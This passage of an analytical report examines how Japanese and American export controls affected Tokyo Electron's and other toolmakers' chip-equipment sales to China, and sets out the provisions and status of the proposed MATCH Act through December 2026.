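| July–September 2022 | 709.2 | 181.2 | 26% |
| October–December 2022 | 467.8 | 107.2 | 23% |
| January–March 2023 | 558.3 | 137.0 | 25% |
| April–June 2023 | 391.7 | 153.9 | 39% |
| July–September 2023 | | | 43% |
| April–June 2024 | | | about 50% |

Tokyo Electron's total sales were falling, so China's rising share of them could overstate the growth in its sales there. In yen, its Chinese sales rose 44%, from ¥107.2 billion in October to December 2022 to ¥153.9 billion in April to June 2023, when they were 39% of its ¥391.7 billion total. Reuters gives ¥102.7 billion for the earlier quarter, or 22.4% of chip-equipment sales, which leaves out the company's small display-equipment business. Measured from that figure, the increase is about 49%.

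Sales to the rest of the world fell by 34% over the same period, which pushed China's share up further. If total sales had stayed at ¥467.8 billion, China's ¥153.9 billion would have been 33% of them. So about 10 points of the 16-point rise in China's share came from higher sales to China, and about 6 from falling sales elsewhere.

The starting point also matters. October to December 2022 was a weak quarter that came just after the American limits. In July to September 2022, Chinese sales were ¥181.2 billion, higher than in April to June 2023.

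Junko Takagi, Tokyo Electron's head of investor relations, told the Financial Times that China's share of sales reached 43% in the following quarter, July to September 2023, up from about 25% a year earlier (Lim, 2023, *Japan's chipmaking companies can't quit the China chip market*). The company's half-year forecast implied total sales of about ¥398 billion for that quarter, so 43% would be about ¥171 billion, close to what Chinese customers had bought in the same quarter of 2022. Most of the rise in share therefore came from weak sales elsewhere. The 50% share in April to June 2024 is better evidence of growth. Even if total sales had been only as high as in the weak April to June quarter of 2023, China's half would be ¥196 billion, more than in any quarter of 2022.

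### Why Chinese factories kept buying

On Tokyo Electron's August 2023 earnings call, chief executive Toshiki Kawai said the company was seeing "extremely strong investment" in China and winning new customers. "This is not just a passing trend for this year," he said. The company explained that Chinese chipmakers were speeding up their spending on mature chips as the United States and its allies restricted advanced equipment.

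Kawamoto said on the same call that the Japanese rules had not affected operations or sales. This was weak evidence, because the rules had been in force for only a few weeks and the sales under discussion all came before they took effect on 23 July. Kawamoto's explanation, that Chinese customers knew about the restrictions and had "reworked their strategies", was more informative. If those customers had moved their spending to machines the rules did not cover, there was no reason for sales to drop when the rules took effect.

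Other companies had similar experiences. Fumiyuki Kanai, chief executive of Kokusai Electric, a Japanese maker of deposition equipment, said small factories were "springing up like mushrooms in China" and expected China's share of Kokusai's sales to rise from just over 40% to just under 50%. In January to March 2024, China made up 43% of sales at Applied Materials and 42% at Lam Research, according to Domino Theory. These American companies saw the surge too, under American rules, so lax Japanese enforcement can't explain it.

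Even Lasertec, which had expected little from China, was expanding there. In the April 2024 Asia Electronics Industry article *Lasertec Focuses on Legacy Products for Power Devices*, Isamu Sumiyoshi, president of the company's Chinese subsidiary, described strong investment supported by national and local governments. Lasertec's main product for China was a mask inspection system for chips at 28 nanometres or larger. Koichi Moriizumi, a director of the parent company, expected Chinese investment to keep accelerating and planned to train more local engineers.

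Kawai's statement held up, since demand lasted well beyond 2023. His forecast for China's share of sales was, if anything, too low. *How will Japan fab tool curbs impact Chinese semiconductor players?* (Chiang and Ke, June 2023) reported that he expected China to account for over 30% of sales in the year to March 2024. China's share was about 40% in the first half of that year.

### Narrow rules or early buying?

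These figures could mean that the rules covered so little of the trade that they did almost no harm. They could also mean that Chinese factories bought machines early because they feared further limits, which would have hidden the harm and delayed it to later years.

The best evidence for the first reading comes from *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi. The study uses monthly trade data from January 2021 to December 2023 to compare Japan's exports of chip equipment to China with its exports to the 42 trusted territories, and with exports of similar machinery the rules didn't cover. Exports to China rose relative to this benchmark after the rules were announced, and rose further after they took effect. The main estimate implies that exports to China from August to December 2023 were about 75% higher than expected from the benchmark.

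Falling exports to Taiwan, one of the trusted territories, made China look stronger by comparison, so Chinese purchases didn't necessarily grow by 75%. Investment in mature chips was also already booming when the rules arrived, and fear of further rules may have added to it, so the increase isn't evidence that licence requirements encourage trade.

Hayakawa and colleagues also couldn't isolate the controlled machines, because Japan's customs data put all chipmaking equipment under a single code. Chinese import data, which separate ten kinds of equipment, showed more mixed results. Imports from Japan of machines for physical vapour deposition, which coat wafers with vaporised material, were roughly two-thirds below the benchmark after July. The rules may have blocked some deposition equipment, although in two of the study's three versions the fall had begun before the rules took effect. Imports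 of one type of lithography machine rose sharply. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest these were older models that the rules didn't cover and that can make power chips for electric cars.

There is also good evidence that Chinese companies bought equipment early. Tokyo Electron's executives said in February 2023 that some were bringing forward deliveries and investment plans because they feared losing access to equipment. Chiang and Ke cited a report by the Chinese outlet Caixin in which investors said most Chinese chipmakers would feel little short-term effect because they had already bought a lot from Japanese suppliers.

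Sales didn't drop after the July deadline, so a rush to beat that date can't be the main explanation. But customers had reason to fear new limits after July too, since Washington tightened its own controls in October 2023 and kept pressing its allies. A factory that buys next year's machines early can't be distinguished from a growing customer until the following year.

Both readings are probably partly right. The rules left out most of what Chinese factories wanted to buy, so the rules themselves cost the companies little. But Chinese factories probably bought some equipment during the boom that they would otherwise have bought later, and the later fall in Chinese sales fits this. Hayakawa and colleagues' data end too early to show how much.

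### The letter of October 2024

American lawmakers concluded from the same sales that Japan could afford to do more. On 15 October 2024 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House of Representatives committee on China, wrote to Shigeo Yamada, Japan's ambassador in Washington. They said claims that export controls had materially hurt companies such as Tokyo Electron "do not appear to stand up to scrutiny" (Wu, 2024, *US Lawmakers Urge Japan to Curb Export of Chip-Making Equipment to China*).

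As evidence, they cited sharp rises in the share prices of Tokyo Electron, ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, and government subsidies for chip factories that were helping the equipment makers' customers. They warned that if Japan didn't act, Washington could require American licences for Japanese machines containing American technology, and could deny American subsidies to companies that sold advanced equipment to China.

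The lawmakers worried, in part, that Chinese companies might use older machines to make advanced chips. In August 2023 Huawei had released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, and experts thought Huawei's supplier, SMIC, might have made it with older equipment. The lawmakers also thought the burden was uneven. Their committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP, later gathered sales figures from five equipment makers for its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion of equipment to Chinese companies already under American restrictions, while the three American companies together sold them $786 million. The committee did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

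The lawmakers were largely right, judging by the record up to that point. Tokyo Electron's finance chief had said that the Japanese rules had no effect on sales, and sales to China had grown since. Share prices are weaker evidence, because investors by then also expected growth from AI.

Domino Theory read the letter as implying restrictions on equipment for mature chips as well, in the range of 50 to 180 nanometres. Sales had been strong under rules that spared mature chips, so they aren't evidence that companies would cope with these wider restrictions. Japanese companies saw losing access to China as a serious problem in itself and feared that Beijing would retaliate by withholding critical minerals, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US House China Committee Pressures for Stricter Semiconductor Regulations Targeting Japanese Companies*. Pressure for tighter limits continued, leading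 in April 2026 to the MATCH Act, a US bill to push Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls.

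## What do the executives say about Chinese rivals and tighter controls?

Tokyo Electron didn't expect its boom in China to last. In early 2025 its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, forecast that China would account for somewhere in the 30% range of sales in the year to March 2026, down from about half in April to June 2024. Chinese demand did weaken across the industry. *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026) reports that five major Japanese equipment suppliers together sold 12% less to China in the year to March 2026 than in the year before.

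This is a modest fall. If a company made 40% of its sales in China and its total sales stayed flat, a 12% drop in its China sales would take China's share to about 35%. The combined figure therefore fits Kawamoto's forecast, although the five companies' results could differ widely.

### Why did sales to China fall?

Wang attributes the fall to China's effort to build its own equipment industry. DIGITIMES, which published the article, had reported in January 2026 that China's "localization" of chip equipment had reached 35%, and in February that the Chinese toolmaker Naura had risen to fifth in the world rankings.

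The 35% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If Chinese factories had finished stocking up on foreign machines, imports would drop and the domestic share would rise without Chinese toolmakers selling any more than before. Naura's climb is stronger evidence because it means Naura is growing faster than some large foreign companies.

Export limits are another possible cause, but the timing doesn't fit well. Washington has made no substantive change to its chip controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's June 2026 analysis, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Those controls also contain exemptions for equipment from allied countries. Existing limits may still have reduced sales indirectly, by persuading Chinese factories to try local machines before new rules cut them off.

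The end of stockpiling probably explains some of the fall too, since Chinese customers bought machines ahead of need in 2023 and 2024. One year of lower sales isn't enough to tell whether they have also switched to Chinese suppliers. Factories that bought too many machines will eventually need more, so sales should recover. If they have switched, sales should keep falling, especially in etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk judges Chinese technology to be at or near the level needed for advanced chips.

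### Kawai on competitors, Kawamoto on the lost sales

Toshiki Kawai, Tokyo Electron's chief executive, played down the Chinese threat in an interview published by The Japan Times in June 2025. "We have access to cutting-edge wafers," he said, predicting that the company would develop new process technology "overwhelmingly faster than Chinese makers". He also said that Tokyo Electron could plan ten years ahead with the world's leading chipmakers, and that investors undervalued its position in AI chips.

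The argument depends on equipment makers learning from the most advanced chipmakers. A chipmaker working on its next generation of chips needs machines that don't exist yet, so it shares its plans and test wafers with a few suppliers. Those suppliers learn about problems years before anyone else, and the chipmaker often installs their machines when production starts. Export controls keep the most advanced production out of China, so Naura and its peers have few customers who can teach them the same things.

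I'd expect this to protect Tokyo Electron's business in Taiwan and South Korea.

Kawai's argument about technology applies much less to the business in China, where most of the sales at stake are of machines for mature chips. A factory making washing-machine controllers doesn't need a supplier with a ten-year roadmap and may prefer a cheaper local machine that the US government can't block, so Tokyo Electron could lose Chinese customers even if he is right.

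Even on technology, "overwhelmingly" is too strong for some products. Tokyo Electron has a near-monopoly in coater/developers, but ChinaTalk's assessment suggests the gap in etching and deposition is much narrower. Chinese machines may process fewer wafers an hour, and their makers would struggle to build enough of them quickly. Competitors can erode these advantages of Tokyo Electron's with money and practice.

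Kawamoto made the more modest claim in December 2025 that equipment for advanced chips, then nearly 40% of sales, would offset the decline in China. If China provides 35% of sales and sales there fall by 12%, the company loses about 4% of its total sales. Sales of equipment for advanced chips would have to grow by only 10.5% to make up for that.

The 2026 figures support Kawamoto. The same 12% fall would reduce sales by about ¥100 billion, based on the ¥2.35 trillion that Tokyo Electron forecast in July 2025. In October 2026, the company forecast that operating profit alone would rise by about ¥544 billion. Unless that forecast proves far too high, AI demand will have made up for the Chinese losses several times over. But the new sales depend on AI spending, while the lost Chinese customers were buying for many industries.

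### Kioxia has a different interest

Controls that take a customer from Tokyo Electron may protect Kioxia from its Chinese rival YMTC. 고 (2026) similarly argues in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* that tighter American limits could delay YMTC and CXMT, a Chinese maker of working memory, and help the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix keep their lead.

Kioxia could gain from tighter controls with fewer drawbacks than Samsung and SK Hynix. Those two have large factories in China that need equipment and upgrades, whereas Kioxia makes its chips in Japan. Extra Chinese supply would also push down the NAND prices that Kioxia's current profits depend on.

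The main reason to doubt the controls is that they could end up speeding Chinese development, as Kioxia's Lorenzo Flores warned in 2022. The evidence since then partly supports him, because China's equipment industry has grown quickly under the controls. If YMTC can eventually equip its factories with Chinese machines, Kioxia will have had a few years of higher prices but will then face a competitor that foreign governments can't restrain through export controls.

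### From Japan's own proposal to the MATCH Act

In January 2025, Japan proposed widening its export controls and opened the draft for public comment. The draft covered more equipment for testing and measuring chips, along with design software, materials and chips themselves, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. It also defined controlled products in more technical detail, which helps exporters, who had complained that the 2023 rules were ambiguous.

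The MATCH Act would go much further by giving Japan and the Netherlands a deadline to match American controls, after which Washington would apply its own to their companies. Senators introduced one version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), in April 2026. A House committee considered a rewritten version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the same month.

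Both versions begin with American officials drawing up two lists. One is of equipment that China can't yet make in quantity to the standard of the world's leading product. The other is of Chinese factories that make advanced chips or belong to particular companies. American diplomats would then ask allies to do three things:

- stop selling the listed equipment anywhere in China, except to existing factories that foreign companies own
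- stop selling anything covered by the bill to the listed factories
- require a licence for servicing machines in those factories

If an ally did not comply by the deadline, the US Commerce Department would impose the restrictions itself. It could lift them once the ally adopted equivalent rules, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened those rules.

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
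|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Servicing at listed factories | licence required, with a policy of refusal | licence required |
| Companies covered | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei, Chinese toolmakers and their affiliates | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already under American restrictions, and Chinese toolmakers |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

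ChinaTalk describes the two versions as identical in substance, both with a 150-day deadline, but the House substitute is more lenient on the deadline. The substitute also doesn't tell officials to refuse servicing licences, although a clause about reports to Congress could imply a similar presumption against granting them.

The Senate bill covers whole companies because a chipmaker can buy a machine for an old factory and move it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers wanted to close this loophole. A company such as SMIC would therefore also lose access to equipment for its mature chips, which the 2023 rules mostly did not restrict.

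### How Washington would control a Japanese machine

The American claim over Japanese products is based on what they contain. Both versions cover foreign machines with any controlled American content, and the Senate text extends this to any American content. Both also cover machines containing chips designed or made with American technology, and almost any modern factory machine contains such chips.

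The ban on sales to listed factories could affect companies that the 2023 rules didn't, such as Disco and Advantest, because it doesn't depend on the type of machine. If YMTC or SMIC wanted a Disco grinder, the American chips in the grinder's control system could be enough to block the sale. Sales of Lasertec's mask inspection machines for mature chips could also be blocked, depending on the buyer.

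The test of what China can make for itself might leave Tokyo Electron free to sell mainly where Chinese rivals are strongest. The company's coater/developers have little competition, so they are likely to end up on the equipment list, while machines with good Chinese alternatives could stay off it. The Senate bill lists some etching and deposition tools by name, including cryogenic etchers, which work at very low temperatures and can cut the deep holes in NAND flash.

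One part of the bill would help Japanese toolmakers by treating Chinese equipment companies as restricted customers. Naura and other Chinese companies would lose access to many foreign components, which might slow them down just as they gain customers because of the rest of the bill.

The House substitute would also require the Commerce Department to write to the chief executives of affected foreign companies when new controls took effect, setting out their obligations and the penalties. ChinaTalk lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology as possible penalties.

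### Would a servicing ban work?

American toolmakers already can't service machines in China's advanced factories, but Tokyo Electron and ASML can. ChinaTalk reports that both companies keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts it cites think the most advanced machines would stop working within a year without this help. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says ending the servicing could make Huawei's existing equipment obsolete within a few years.

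These predictions seem too confident when applied to Tokyo Electron's machines. Most of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese, hired locally, and could join the chipmakers if Tokyo Electron had to leave. Spare parts are a harder problem, but unauthorised suppliers already make many of them, and Chinese etching and deposition machines could replace some of the equipment. China has no good substitute for ASML's lithography machines. A servicing ban might therefore hurt Chinese chipmaking mainly by cutting off support for ASML's machines, while Tokyo Electron lost business to local firms without much effect on what China could make.

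According to ChinaTalk, the income at stake from servicing in China is up to 25% of a company's total. That is hard to believe for Tokyo Electron, because if China provided 40% of its sales, servicing would have to make up more than 60% of its Chinese business to reach 25%. The figure more likely describes servicing worldwide.

### Equal treatment or American overreach?

Supporters of tighter controls have a good argument about fairness. American companies gave up this business assuming that allies would follow, but according to the congressional figures for 2024, Tokyo Electron sold more to restricted Chinese companies than the three large American toolmakers combined. FDD Action adds that Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older lithography machines and used them to print advanced chips in several passes. Supporters also want to preserve the American lead in AI, and a gap in the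 controls weakens that effort whichever country's companies sell through it.

The Dutch government's main objection to the U.S. bill is that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch government at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reported that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and have reason to publicise disagreements among American allies, but the objections were made publicly.

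Allies have refused to follow American export controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects the MATCH Act to cause less trouble, because Washington has been negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands for years and the bill threatens particular companies rather than a country's energy supply. That view may underrate how much ASML matters to the Dutch. JPMorgan estimates that the bill could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

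### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Congress is trying to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July the plan was to add it to a package of amendments to the Senate's version, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The White House was still opposed in August, Semafor reported. By 12 November the House speaker, Mike Johnson, saw growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

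Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last the plan needed, agreed on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators kept the 150-day deadline but softened the servicing rules, so companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. How much this helps Tokyo Electron depends on how often officials grant permission.

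Congress hopes to vote before its year-end break. If the bill became law at the end of December, Japan would have until about the end of May 2027 to comply, or longer if Washington granted an extension. Chinese factories could stockpile machines and spare parts in the meantime, a risk both April texts mention. Japanese toolmakers could therefore report strong sales to China in early 2027, as they did in 2023 for the same reason, without having won back any customers from Naura.
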